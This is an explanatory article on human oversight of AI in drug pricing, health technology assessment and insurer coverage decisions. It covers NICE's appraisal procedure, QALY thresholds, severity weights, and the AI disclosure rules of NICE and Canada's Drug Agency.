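# Human oversight of AI in drug pricing and reimbursement decisions

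## How medicines are priced and reimbursed, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI in drug pricing and reimbursement is the checking people do when software helps decide which medicines a health system or insurer pays for, at what price and for which patients. Regulators decide separately whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. The organisation that pays, called the payer, may be a public fund, an insurer or a pharmacy benefit manager (a firm that runs drug coverage for insurers or employers). Many payers rely on health technology assessment (HTA), a structured review of a medicine's benefits, harms and costs, to help decide whether to pay for it. The agencies that carry out HTA, called assessment bodies, include the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in England, IQWiG in Germany and Canada's Drug Agency.

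The AI tools used in pricing and reimbursement include machine-learning programs, which learn from existing data to sort documents or requests, and generative AI, which writes text and computer code. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessment work used AI only for a few narrow tasks until about 2023. General-purpose generative models then removed the need to train a separate model for each task. The paper summarises a January 2025 meeting of 94 delegates, half from agencies and payers and half from drug and device companies. It therefore records what informed people reported and agreed on at that date, but does not measure how often anyone uses the tools.

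### From the company's evidence to the committee's recommendation

England is a convenient example because NICE publishes its procedure step by step. According to *How we develop technology appraisal guidance*, the substantive work begins with a scope, a document that defines the condition, the patients, the medicine and the current treatments it will be compared with. The company then gathers its evidence, mostly from clinical trials, though some may be real-world evidence drawn from routine health data. It finds and combines the trials through a systematic review of the literature. Trowman and colleagues report that writing search strings, screening abstracts and extracting data are among the most common uses of generative AI in HTA. They also list network meta-analysis, a statistical method for comparing medicines that no trial has tested against each other.

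The company also builds an economic model, usually in a spreadsheet or code, that projects a medicine's costs and health effects over time. A typical model divides a disease into health states, such as stable illness, worsening illness and death, and calculates how long patients spend in each with the new medicine and with current treatment. Trials often end long before patients die, so the model has to project the results beyond the trial period. NICE asks for several scenarios for those later years, including one in which the medicine brings no further benefit after patients stop taking it. Generative AI is also a tool for writing new models or adapting existing ones to another country.

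The unit of health in most such models is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Each health state receives a value, called a utility. The utility is 1 for full health, 0 for a state equivalent to being dead, and negative for a state that people consider worse than death, according to an August 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and the values attached to their answers come from surveys of the general public. Analysts multiply the utility of each state by the years spent in it and add up the results, so two years at a utility of 0.5 make one QALY. NICE's standard method also discounts future costs and health effects by 3.5% a year.

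The model's main result is the cost per QALY gained, a medicine's extra cost divided by its extra QALYs, compared with current treatment:

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new medicine − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new medicine − QALYs with current treatment)

The costs in the formula include both the drugs and the care that goes with each treatment. A medicine that costs £30,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds one QALY has a ratio of £30,000 per QALY gained. The ratio is also positive when a medicine is both cheaper and less effective than current treatment, but it then measures the money saved for each QALY lost.

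The company sends its evidence and model to the assessment body as a dossier. For an ordinary appraisal of a single medicine, *Developing the guidance*, the process chapter of NICE's manual, requires the company to submit within 56 days of being invited. Its medical director, or an equivalent senior officer, must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed for the scope. The model must run in standard software such as Excel or R, and NICE must have full access to the code. These requirements apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Trowman and colleagues report that companies have begun to use generative AI to draft dossiers and adapt them for other countries.

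An independent academic centre, which NICE calls the external assessment group, then reviews the dossier. Its analysts check the evidence, question the company and may change the model and rerun it. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), from the ABPI, the trade body for drug companies in the UK, found that the cost per QALY behind the final decision was closer to the external group's estimate than to the company's in 70% of topics in 2024–2025, up from 55% a year earlier. These figures show which estimate the committee preferred, not which was right, but they suggest that expert review of the company's model changes results.

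Assessment bodies vary widely in how much they use AI themselves. Some give staff no access to generative AI, while others are testing existing tools or developing their own. NICE considers it highly likely that AI methods will soon inform the evidence it receives, and one aim of its position statement on AI is to help external groups and committees critique such evidence.

The dossier and the critique go to an appraisal committee, a group of experts and lay members that weighs the evidence and makes the recommendation. NICE recruits members from the health service, universities, life sciences companies and the regulatory field, along with lay people who understand the views of patients and the public. Clinical and patient experts speak to the committee, which holds most of its discussions in public. If the committee is inclined to reject a medicine or to restrict its use more tightly than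 the licence does, NICE publishes draft guidance, takes comments for four weeks and holds a second meeting. For selected low-risk topics, NICE lets the committee decide outside a formal meeting, after considering how likely an error is and what harm it would do. Many proposals for overseeing software share the idea that the amount of human attention should depend on the risk, though NICE's rule does not concern AI. Trowman and colleagues report that the delegates discussed using AI to help committees, for instance by informing their deliberations, and agreed that it should not replace those deliberations.

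Committees compare the cost per QALY gained with a threshold, the figure up to which an assessment body normally recommends a medicine. NICE uses a range, which rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. NICE attributes the change to a government decision about how much the country should spend on medicines. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* sets out a limited power for ministers to direct which core threshold NICE uses. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate level of £100,000. NICE's committees can depart from both figures. They may reject a medicine below the range if they distrust the model, or accept one above it if the case is strong enough. A 2026 review of 19 high-income countries, cited by POST, found that 15 use QALYs in their decisions but only England, Ireland and the Netherlands have a formal and explicit threshold.

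### Price, funding and the individual patient

NICE's committee has no power to recommend a price, but it can consider a discount or other commercial arrangement that the company offers to the National Health Service (NHS). Companies have good reason to offer one, because a lower price reduces the cost per QALY gained. NICE expects them to pursue a suitable arrangement from the start of the evaluation. If the cost per QALY in a submission is far above the threshold, NICE may pause the evaluation.

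Many of these discounts are confidential, which limits who can check the final calculation. A company's model must let the user enter any discount from 0% to 100% for every medicine in the treatment pathway. The external group enters the real discounts and reports the results to the committee in a confidential appendix, so the company never learns what its competitors charge. If publishing the cost per QALY would reveal a discount, NICE tells the public only whether it is above or below the level at which the medicine may offer value for money. An outsider can therefore test the model's logic but often cannot reproduce the number the committee relied on. Confidentiality also affects the choice of AI tools, because anyone who enters these prices into an outside service needs to know where the data will be stored. The delegates raised this concern about confidential information in general.

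A natural use for AI at this step is to estimate, from earlier agreements, what price a payer is likely to accept. The 2025 meeting did not discuss generative AI in price negotiations, so its account of common uses does not show how widely such forecasting is used.

Once NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS must normally fund it within three months. Elsewhere, especially in the United States, payers often also require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The patient's doctor sends a request with supporting documents, and the payer compares them with its coverage rules. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), the US health policy organisation KFF calls prior authorization arguably the most visible and contested use of AI by health insurers. Insurers evaluate and decide requests with AI tools that draw on patterns in large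 datasets, the submitted documents and the payer's rules. The tools are meant to reduce doctors' paperwork and give patients quicker answers, while disputes over their use are mostly about denials.

### Listing decisions and coverage decisions

The committee's recommendation is part of a listing decision, which determines whether, for whom and on what terms a health system pays for a medicine. The insurer's answer to a doctor is a coverage decision, which determines whether a payer will pay for a medicine for one patient. Both can involve the same drug and evidence, but they go wrong in different ways.

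If a search misses an important trial, or a formula in an economic model points to the wrong cell, and nobody notices, the error reaches every patient with the condition. It can also harm people with other conditions, because money spent on a poor purchase is no longer available for their care. But there are few listing decisions, and many people look at each. NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year, 91% of those it evaluates, which implies fewer than 80 evaluations, few enough for experts to read each one closely.

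Coverage decisions are far more numerous, and the volume of requests and documents makes them attractive to automate. A mistaken refusal harms one patient, but if the mistake lies in the software, the same refusal may recur across thousands of files, each of which looks like an isolated case to the person handling it. KFF gives an example from a related task, selecting patients for extra care. A commercial algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, so it gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less ill. A reviewer looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to doubt it, because the fault shows up only when someone compares groups.

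The routes of appeal also differ. In England, organisations that take part in a NICE appraisal as consultees can appeal against the final draft guidance before NICE issues it. Consultees include the company, national patient groups and professional bodies, but not individual patients. When an insurer refuses a request, the patient or doctor has to object, usually while treatment is on hold. Doctors and patients now use AI to draft these appeals, so both the refusal and the appeal may have involved software.

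Assessing a medicine and deciding whether to cover it for an individual patient also fall under different laws. NICE's recommendations have force because regulations require the NHS to provide funding. A refusal to cover an individual patient falls under insurance law, the patient's contract or the rules of a public programme. A safeguard legislated for insurers may therefore not cover the assessment of medicines, and an assessment body's policy on AI does not bind insurers.

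### What the software does, and when a person checks it

US federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. KFF considers the definition partly outdated because it does not fully address generative AI. Another drawback, for questions of oversight, is that it groups very different roles together.

Software prepares evidence when it gives people material for a judgement they still have to make, such as search terms, a table of trial results or draft model code. It makes an automated recommendation when it proposes a result, such as a study to exclude, a price or a denial, before any person has reached it. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

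One program can fill more than one of these roles, depending on which result is being considered. For the committee, a tool that screens abstracts for a systematic review only prepares evidence, because the members will form their own opinion of the medicine. But the tool also recommends whether to include each abstract, and if no analyst checks the ones it rejects, it decides what the committee will never see. In that case, it is true that "the committee makes the decision", but this is little help in understanding the screening.

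The strictest form of human review, known as human in the loop, requires a person to review every output before it takes effect. Its weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who approves everything in a few seconds meets the formal requirement but adds very little scrutiny.

Checking a sample of the software's outputs takes less work than checking them all and can show how often the software errs, but it corrects only the errors in the sample and in effect leaves the other decisions to the software. If a tool excludes 9,000 abstracts, 1% of them wrongly, and an analyst rereads 450, she will probably find four or five mistakes. About 85 will remain among the abstracts she did not read, unless what she found leads her to go back over the rest.

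When decisions are reviewed only on appeal, the person harmed by an error has to challenge it. To do that, they must know about the decision, understand the grounds for it, and have the time and health to object. Appeals also miss approvals that the payer should have refused, since a patient has no reason to contest them.

The delegates at the 2025 meeting wanted the form of review to depend on how AI is used. They contrasted reformatting a document with involving AI directly in reimbursement recommendations, and proposed a range of practices from checking a sample of the output to outright prohibition. Trowman and colleagues also see a need for a working definition of levels of human oversight, because countries may interpret "human in the loop" differently. Without a definition, a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't specify how many outputs that person reads, or whether they read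 them before or after the outputs take effect. KFF also asks who the reviewers are and what means they have to override the software. Its question is about insurers, but it applies equally to assessment bodies.

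## Which judgements the evidence alone does not settle

A clinical trial can show how much longer patients live on a new medicine than on an old one, but not how much a health system should pay for the extra time, or whether a severely ill patient's extra year should count for more than someone else's. The argument for leaving the final recommendation to people rests on questions like these, and on some factual questions that the data cannot answer yet. Software might one day forecast survival better than a committee, which would help with the factual questions but would not settle how to rank one group of patients against another.

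### A worked example

The medicine and figures in this example are invented. The medicine treats a severe illness in people in their late fifties. Without the illness, they could expect 13 more QALYs, after discounting. On current treatment they can expect 1.9. The company's model estimates 2.7 QALYs on the new medicine, a gain of 0.8, at an extra cost of £30,000 per patient. Patients gained 0.3 of the 0.8 QALYs during the trial, and the model projects the other 0.5.

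Dividing £30,000 by 0.8 gives £37,500 per QALY gained, above the current range of £25,000–£35,000. But the illness is severe enough for NICE to multiply the gain by 1.2, which gives 0.96 weighted QALYs and £31,250 per weighted QALY, inside the range. If the committee distrusts the projection and credits only 0.3 of the projected 0.5 QALYs, the total gain falls to 0.6, and the result is £50,000 unweighted or £41,667 weighted, both above the range.

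NICE also asks for the net health benefit, which expresses the comparison in units of health:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ value placed on one QALY)

The last term is an estimate of how much health the same money would produce elsewhere in the NHS. A negative result means paying for the medicine would lower the population's overall health. NICE wants the calculation at both ends of its range, with and without the severity weight.

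| QALYs credited | Severity weight | Cost per QALY gained | Net health benefit at £25,000 | Net health benefit at £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | £37,500 | −0.40 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | £31,250 | −0.24 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | none | £50,000 | −0.60 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | £41,667 | −0.48 | −0.14 |

A spreadsheet can calculate the values in this table, but the committee has to choose which row to use. Within the range, NICE also expects committees to explain how they took account of uncertainty, health inequalities and benefits that the QALY does not capture.

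### What to compare, and how far to project

The cost per QALY in the example depends on which treatment counts as "current treatment". Suppose that many clinics prescribe an older drug off label, meaning for a use its licence does not cover, and that this drug costs £2,000 more than the standard treatment and gives patients 2.2 QALYs. Compared with the older drug, the new medicine costs £28,000 more and adds only 0.5 QALYs, or £56,000 per QALY. NICE lets a committee use an off-label drug as the comparator if it is part of established practice.

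Prescription data can show how many patients take the older drug, but they are less help when established practice is poor value and the committee has to decide whether to keep it as a comparator. NICE points the committee to whether other NICE guidance recommends the treatment and whether doctors will keep using it until something new replaces it. Keeping an overpriced treatment as the comparator makes a new medicine look cheap and can carry an old mistake into the new decision, but dropping it means comparing the medicine with care that patients do not receive.

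When treatments differ in their effect on survival, NICE wants the model to cover the patient's whole life. Analysts do this by fitting statistical curves to the trial results and extending them. Several curves can match the same trial closely and then diverge over the following twenty years, so the committee has to judge which one to believe.

Whether a drug's effect will last is a factual question, though nobody will know the answer for years. Committee members can ask clinicians whether a lasting effect is plausible given how the drug works. That is a practical reason to involve committee members, not a reason of principle. If researchers checked both forecasts against long-term follow-up and found the software's more accurate, the case for preferring the committee's would weaken.

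### How much uncertainty to accept

Even if a program could calculate exactly how likely the medicine in the example is to be good value, somebody would still have to decide how high that probability must be to approve it. A wrong approval harms other patients, and a wrong refusal harms those who needed the medicine. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

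NICE tells its committees to look for more certainty as the cost to the NHS rises. They may accept less certainty for rare diseases, for children and for innovative and complex treatments, where good evidence is hard to gather. But they should be cautious if the company could have produced better evidence. To decide whether it could have, members must judge what trial would have been feasible, for example in a disease with only a few hundred patients.

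A committee can sometimes put off the decision. Under managed access, the NHS pays for a promising medicine from a dedicated fund for up to five years while researchers collect more data. If the committee then rejects it, patients who have not started treatment cannot have it. For the invented medicine, longer follow-up might show whether the projected 0.5 QALYs are real. NICE offers managed access only when more data could resolve the uncertainty, so it cannot settle disagreements about values, such as how much extra weight a severe illness deserves.

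### How much extra weight severe illness deserves

NICE's standard method counts every QALY equally, and the severity weight departs from it. NICE measures severity in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that patients on current treatment lose because of their illness, which in the example is 13 − 1.9 = 11.1. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they could have expected without the illness, here 11.1 ÷ 13, or about 0.85.

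| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

Patients get the higher of the two weights. Those in the example narrowly qualify for 1.2, on proportional shortfall alone, with an unrounded figure of 0.854. If new quality-of-life data added 0.1 QALYs to the estimate for each treatment, the shortfall would drop to 0.846 and the weight would no longer apply. The cost per QALY would rise from £31,250 back to £37,500, although the medicine would still add 0.8 QALYs. Choosing the older off-label drug as the comparator would also remove the weight.

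NICE chose the cut-offs largely to keep spending steady. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, several of whom work at NICE, describes the process. Until 2022 NICE had an end-of-life rule, which gave a weight of about 1.7 to medicines that added at least three months to the lives of patients with less than two years to live. NICE set the new weights so that the average across past decisions would stay about the same. The average was 1.116 for 464 earlier decisions and 1.125 for 91 decisions under the new rule. According to the Office of Health Economics, a UK research organisation, surveys of the British public had typically found no support for giving extra weight to the end of life.

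Surveys can measure how people value treating severe illness, but they do not settle how much weight NICE should give to severity. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* describes a survey of 997 people in England and Wales, who on average considered an illness severe at a proportional shortfall of about 50% and very severe at about 65%. NICE uses 85% and 95%. In the Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, the weight people gave to treating sicker patients levelled off at about 1.7 beyond a shortfall of 65%. With that weight, the invented medicine would cost about £22,000 per QALY, below the bottom of NICE's range, without any change in the medicine or its price.

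The ABPI commissioned and paid for this research, according to Pharmacy Business' *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions*, and the drug companies it represents would gain from more generous weights. That is a good reason to wait for a second study, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. NICE and the health department have commissioned one, and its final report is due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). Even with a flawless survey, NICE would still have to decide whether to follow the average respondent, and which other care to give up to pay for the change.

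### What counts as fair between groups of patients

Choosing between absolute and proportional shortfall also means favouring some age groups over others. A child with a lifelong illness can lose far more QALYs than a pensioner. From the age of about 62, people in the general population have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so almost no illness at that age can reach the first cut-off for absolute shortfall. In the past decisions that Wailoo and colleagues analysed, every case with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs involved patients who started treatment before the age of 20. Proportional shortfall gives older people another way to qualify, because an illness can still take nearly all the QALYs they have left.

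Replacing the end-of-life rule moved priority from some patients to others. About a quarter of the earlier decisions that had failed the old test would have received extra weight under the new one, while 9% of those that had passed would have lost it. Among the decisions made since 2022, one drug combination for a form of lung cancer would probably have qualified under the old rule but received no extra weight under the new one, because the patients' proportional shortfall was slightly below 0.85. Data can show who gains and who loses from each rule, but not whether it is worse to lose the most years or the largest share of one's remaining years. That is a moral question, which NICE has settled for now by using whichever measure gives more weight.

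Committees have more freedom with health inequalities. If robust evidence shows that a medicine would affect them substantially, NICE lets committees be flexible about the cost-effectiveness range, but they must consider what other care the spending would displace and give a reason. They may accept weaker evidence on inequalities if barriers to care or research caused the gaps. They may also exclude a subgroup of patients from a recommendation, even when the medicine is good value across the population, if the exclusion is ethical, clinically justified and lawful under equality legislation. The patients whose care a new medicine displaces are the hardest to be fair to, because nobody knows who they are and no expert speaks for them at the meeting.

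### Who sets the threshold in England

At £31,250 per QALY, the invented medicine would have been above the £30,000 top of NICE's old range. It falls within the new range because ministers raised it, using a power to direct NICE on the figure that they gained only in March 2026. Before then, NICE set the range itself and had to consult on changes to its methods. It no longer has to consult on changes that follow from a ministerial direction. NICE keeps control of its other methods, and ministers still may not dictate the substance of its guidance. NICE expects the higher range to let it approve three to five more medicines or new uses a year.

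The most the NHS should pay for a QALY is partly a factual question. In principle, the limit is what a QALY costs in the care that a new medicine displaces, because paying more would lose more health than it gains. Researchers can try to estimate this cost, but NICE does not have complete information on the costs and QALYs of everything else the NHS does.

The UK government also wants the threshold to reflect industrial policy, economic growth and investment, none of which an economic model of a medicine measures. If a higher threshold attracts investment but leaves less money for other patients, whether to accept that trade-off is a political choice. The government argues that elected ministers should make it. NICE's chief executive agrees that government should decide how much to spend on health and medicines.

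The UK government received 203 responses to its consultation, and 76% of them opposed dropping the duty to consult. Respondents worried about political interference and about a net loss of health if money moved from other care to new medicines. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, but Parliament also raised doubts. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) reports that a joint committee of both Houses drew attention to the regulations for "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power". It also lists a Lords committee's complaint that the supporting documents did not explain the policy's objective well enough. In addition, 38 MPs signed a motion to annul the regulations (UK Parliament, *Health and Social Care*, 2026).

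### Accountability for reasonableness

Since people will go on disagreeing about severity, fairness and the threshold, one response is to ask whether the procedure is fair even to those who lose. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test of this kind, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". They had American health insurers in mind, but the test suits any organisation that limits care. It has four conditions:

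- Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied health needs from a limited budget.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

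A fixed formula could do better than a committee on publicity, because anyone can read it and, with the same inputs, reproduce the result. NICE publishes the company's evidence, the external group's report and its own replies to comments, with confidential material removed, yet ABPI (2025) found that the reasons for committee decisions within the threshold range were often unclear, especially how much each factor had counted. Generative AI can write a fluent justification for a recommendation, but the text does not record how the recommendation was calculated, so a reader cannot assume that the stated reason was the real one.

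Relevance depends on the people who design and approve a system, who can restrict it to considerations that most people accept. If the system instead learns from past decisions, it may pick up a pattern that nobody would defend, much as the algorithm in KFF's example used past spending as a measure of medical need. The system's role is also open to public debate. NICE's stated principle is that AI should augment people, not replace them, and in August 2026 NICE announced a public dialogue that will cover what role AI should play in its work.

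Appeals can be about facts or rules. Software could help with the facts, because it can rerun a model within minutes when new data arrive. But a patient group may accept every number and still argue that the rule is unfair or does not fit this illness. Only someone with the authority to change the rule or set it aside can answer that. Enforcement has to come from a court, a regulator or a legislature that can compel the organisation to explain its decisions and correct its mistakes. A log of the software's steps would make that easier.

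A decision made by people can still fail the test. If a committee voted in private and gave no reasons, it would fail the publicity requirement, and nobody could tell whether its reasons were relevant.

### The case for automating more of the decision

Much of committees' work already consists of following rules. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) covers the calculation of shortfall, and once everyone agrees on the inputs, committees can read the weight from a table. A program would do this at least as reliably as a person.

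Critics can also point to uneven results. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, a conference abstract by Rupniewska, Qureshi and colleagues at the consultancy Lumanity, covers 41 appraisals in which the drug company claimed a severity weight. The external assessment group disagreed at least partly in 15. The committee sided with the group in seven of those and with the drug company in three, took a middle course in four, and was stricter than either in one. These results don't prove inconsistency, because the cases differed. Testing for it would require giving identical dossiers to separate committees. The disputes were also mostly about inputs, such as the natural course of the disease and patients' quality of life, which someone would still have had to settle even if a program had applied the table of severity weights perfectly.

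Delay is a more serious objection, because people are ill while they wait. Suppose the invented medicine would treat 500 patients a year and the appraisal takes six months longer than necessary. If 250 patients miss treatment altogether, they lose 200 QALYs between them, but the NHS keeps £7.5 million, which would produce about 214 QALYs for other patients at £35,000 per QALY. Delaying a medicine that costs £37,500 per QALY is therefore terrible for the people who need it but does not reduce the health of the population overall, whereas delaying one that costs £10,000 per QALY would.

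Replacing the committee would save little of that time, because the company would still need time to submit its evidence and the public would still need time to comment on a negative draft. Preparing and checking evidence faster would probably save more. Some delays have nothing to do with analysis. When the threshold was about to rise, NICE warned in its *Rationale for implementation approach* that companies might hold back their medicines until the higher figure applied, which could create a backlog, so it applied the new range to appraisals already under way.

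Defenders of committees reply that applying a rule is different from choosing it or making an exception to it. This is true of the severity table, since people chose the cut-offs and would still do so if a program looked up the weight. Rupniewska and colleagues found one exception, an appraisal in which the committee accepted a weight of 1.2 although the medicine did not meet the formal criteria. In four other appraisals, companies asked for 1.7 when some of their comparisons met only the criteria for 1.2, and all four requests failed.

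But if exceptions are so rare, the same reply could support a system in which software decides ordinary cases and passes the unusual ones to people. The software would have difficulty recognising the unusual ones. A program can flag a shortfall of 0.846 as borderline, but not something that nobody entered as data, such as a patient's account at the meeting of a symptom that the quality-of-life questionnaire misses. Somebody therefore has to look at each case at least closely enough to see whether the rule fits. Parts of NICE's guidance are also too vague to automate as they stand. Before a program could apply the requirement for an "increasingly stronger case" above £35,000, someone would have to define it in numbers, and that person would be making policy.

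A program could try to infer those numbers from committees' past decisions, but it would have few cases to learn from. Wailoo and colleagues count 48 decisions in 2023, and they could not calculate shortfall for 36% of the 570 they reviewed from 2011 to 2019. Nearly all the precedents date from before the threshold rose, so a program that learned from them would reproduce the old range and any inconsistency that the critics hoped to remove.

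## What assessment bodies have written into their rules

NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and IQWiG all address AI in their guidance or methods. Most of what they have written concerns the evidence that drug companies submit, and far less concerns the agencies' own use of AI. The position statements from NICE and Canada's Drug Agency do not expressly rule out a final recommendation made by software. Such documents record what an agency asks for and are not evidence that companies comply or that the agency checks.

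### When a company may use AI, and what it has to declare

Canada's Drug Agency modelled its rules on NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), a position statement on AI in the evidence NICE considers. Its duties apply to "submitting organisations", which include external assessment groups as well as drug companies. The academics who check a company's model therefore have the same duties if they use AI in their own analyses.

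NICE says companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value. If a more common and more explainable method could give a robust answer, the company should present that method first and add the AI analysis as a supplement. It should also set out its assumptions and consider whether the results are plausible. If a method's workings are opaque, NICE asks for an explanation in lay language, which matters because some committee members are lay people.

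A company that plans to use AI should discuss it with NICE, early on through NICE's advice service and later with its technical teams. When it submits its evidence, the company should declare that it used AI, explain why it chose the method, and describe how it applied the method and what people contributed. It should also list the risks it found and what it did about them. These risks include attacks in which someone tampers with the data or hides instructions in text the software reads. The company stays accountable for everything in the submission, including errors made by a supplier's software.

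NICE words nearly all of these duties with "should". In the statement's 16 positions, the only specific task it requires with "must" is reporting how AI extracted and prepared real-world data. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, a set of slides by NICE associate director Sonabend-Friend (2026), helps explain the mild wording. It describes a position statement as preliminary guidance for methods still in development, whereas a methods manual sets out how NICE carries out its assessments.

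The statement sets no penalty for failing to declare AI use, and a reader often can't tell who or what wrote the formulas in a finished spreadsheet, so NICE depends largely on companies to tell it. In its 2026/27 delivery plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE writes that it believes companies are using AI for several assessment tasks. Companies are supposed to declare this use, so the cautious wording suggests that their declarations have not given NICE a full picture.

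The *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from Canada's Drug Agency follows all of NICE's positions and lists three main changes. It takes its definition of AI from a proposed Canadian law, refers companies to Canadian legislation, and adds a paragraph on ethics. The principles in that paragraph include safety, responsibility, equity and sustainability, but the agency does not explain how a company would show that an economic model met them.

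The two agencies also set slightly different conditions for using AI. NICE allows it only if it has demonstrable value, while the matching passage in the Canadian statement allows it only if the company has adequately reduced the risks. A safe tool that adds no value would meet the Canadian condition but not NICE's, although the Canadian agency writes elsewhere that AI should add value.

The other difference concerns who designs an economic model. One possible use listed by Canada's Drug Agency is software that writes a model's code after people have planned its structure. In NICE's list, the planning before this step can now be either "AI-assisted or human-led". That wording leaves more room for software in planning, when someone chooses which health states to include and what to assume happens to patients after the trial ends. Neither agency endorses the uses it lists. NICE's text is still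 dated August 2024 but cites research from 2025, so NICE has revised it since.

### What "human in the loop" means in these texts

Both agencies want AI to augment people, not replace them, which they explain as having "a capable and informed human in the loop". Neither defines the phrase in its strict sense, that a person reviews every output before it takes effect. As an example, NICE says a company should carry out technical and external validation and present the results.

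Technical validation checks that a method works as intended, and external validation compares its results with data not used to build it. Both test the method on a set of cases, but don't require anyone to read the outputs that follow. A company could test a screening tool on 500 abstracts, report good results, let the tool exclude another 9,000 that nobody reads, and argue that it had followed the rule. The words "capable and informed" suggest that NICE expects more than this, but it does not state how much a person must read or what they need to know to count as capable.

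In July 2026 Canada's Drug Agency issued more specific guidance on using AI to produce real-world evidence. According to McCool, in *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, the agency wants people to oversee the work actively from start to finish and does not accept a "cursory sign off" at the end. Someone who sees only the finished dataset is unlikely to notice what the software misread. The agency cannot watch a company's staff at work, but it asks for information about them.

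### What a Canadian submission must disclose about its reviewers

The law firm Smart & Biggar describes the July guidance as covering AI that extracts variables from unstructured data. Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in free text, such as doctors' letters and scan reports. To compare two cancer drugs, an analyst needs a table showing when each patient's disease got worse, and a person or software has to extract those dates from the text.

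People reading the records should remain the main method wherever that gives robust results, McCool reports, and AI may supplement them. An article on the legal site Mondaq lists what a company should disclose when it does use AI. On the people involved, the list includes:

- the qualifications and expertise of those responsible for extracting the data and for ruling on doubtful cases
- measures of how far the reviewers agreed with one another
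- the method they used to settle disputes
- who reviewed or labelled the data for training and testing the software, and whether they reached consistent results

The company also has to identify the software and its version and, for a large language model, the settings and prompting strategy. It should explain how the system handles negation, dates and ambiguous terms. For example, a letter that reads "no spread to the liver" contains the words "spread to the liver", and a mention of chemotherapy may refer to treatment ten years ago.

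The agreement figures matter because the company measures the software's accuracy against the reviewers' answers. If two specialists often read the same letter differently, a claim that the software is 95% accurate depends on whose reading counts as correct.

A simple percentage can hide such disagreement. Suppose two reviewers read the notes of the same 200 patients and each marks 20 as getting worse, but only 10 patients are on both lists. The reviewers still agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%, mostly because neither marked 170 of them. They agree on only a third of the 30 patients whom at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.44 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A company that reported only the 90% would make its reviewers look far more consistent than they were.

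How a company settles disagreements between its two reviewers also affects how much human scrutiny the final answers receive. The reviewers might discuss each disagreement and have a third specialist decide, or the company might accept the software's answer whenever they disagree, which leaves the hardest cases to the software. Both procedures involve people, so an assessor could tell which one the company used only if it described how it settled disputes.

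Mondaq also reports that companies should test the software in important subgroups of patients and consider how its errors could affect the analysis. An overall error rate doesn't show whether the software makes more errors in one treatment group than in the other. If it misses one in ten cases of worsening disease in both groups, the comparison between the drugs may change little. But patients on the new medicine may attend specialist centres whose letters use a different format. If the software misses more cases in those letters, the new medicine will look better than it is.

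Neither Mondaq nor McCool mentions a minimum level of agreement between reviewers or a minimum number of records that people must read. The guidance appears to let assessors decide whether the disclosed figures are good enough. Guidance outside Canada takes a similar approach. Becaris Publishing reports that, under NICE's framework for real-world evidence, researchers should also conduct and report validation studies when they turn unstructured records into structured data.

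### Why estimates of a medicine's effect need extra checks

Both agencies single out causal inference as a higher-risk use of AI. Here, that means estimating how much better one treatment works than another when no trial has settled the question. NICE's reason is that such an estimate is potentially very influential.

In the worked example, a flawed comparison that raised the invented medicine's estimated gain from 0.6 to 0.8 QALYs would move the weighted result from above NICE's range to inside it. A typing error in a summary would not change the result, and a reader might well notice it.

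The estimate is also easy to get wrong because doctors choose which patients get a medicine. If they give a new drug mostly to younger and fitter patients, those patients will live longer even if the drug does nothing. Analysts try to correct for this by comparing patients who are alike in characteristics such as age and stage of disease. Machine learning can select which characteristics to adjust for and handle complicated relationships between them. NICE accepts that this may reduce bias and make the estimate more precise. But nobody knows the true effect, so analysts can't tell a wrong estimate from a right one by looking at it.

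Companies should therefore run sensitivity analyses, which vary the assumptions to see whether the result changes. They should also compare the result with those of other suitable methods and with the available clinical evidence, a step both agencies call triangulation. Ideally, they should also provide simulations run by an independent party, following a plan fixed in advance and without using the real outcomes.

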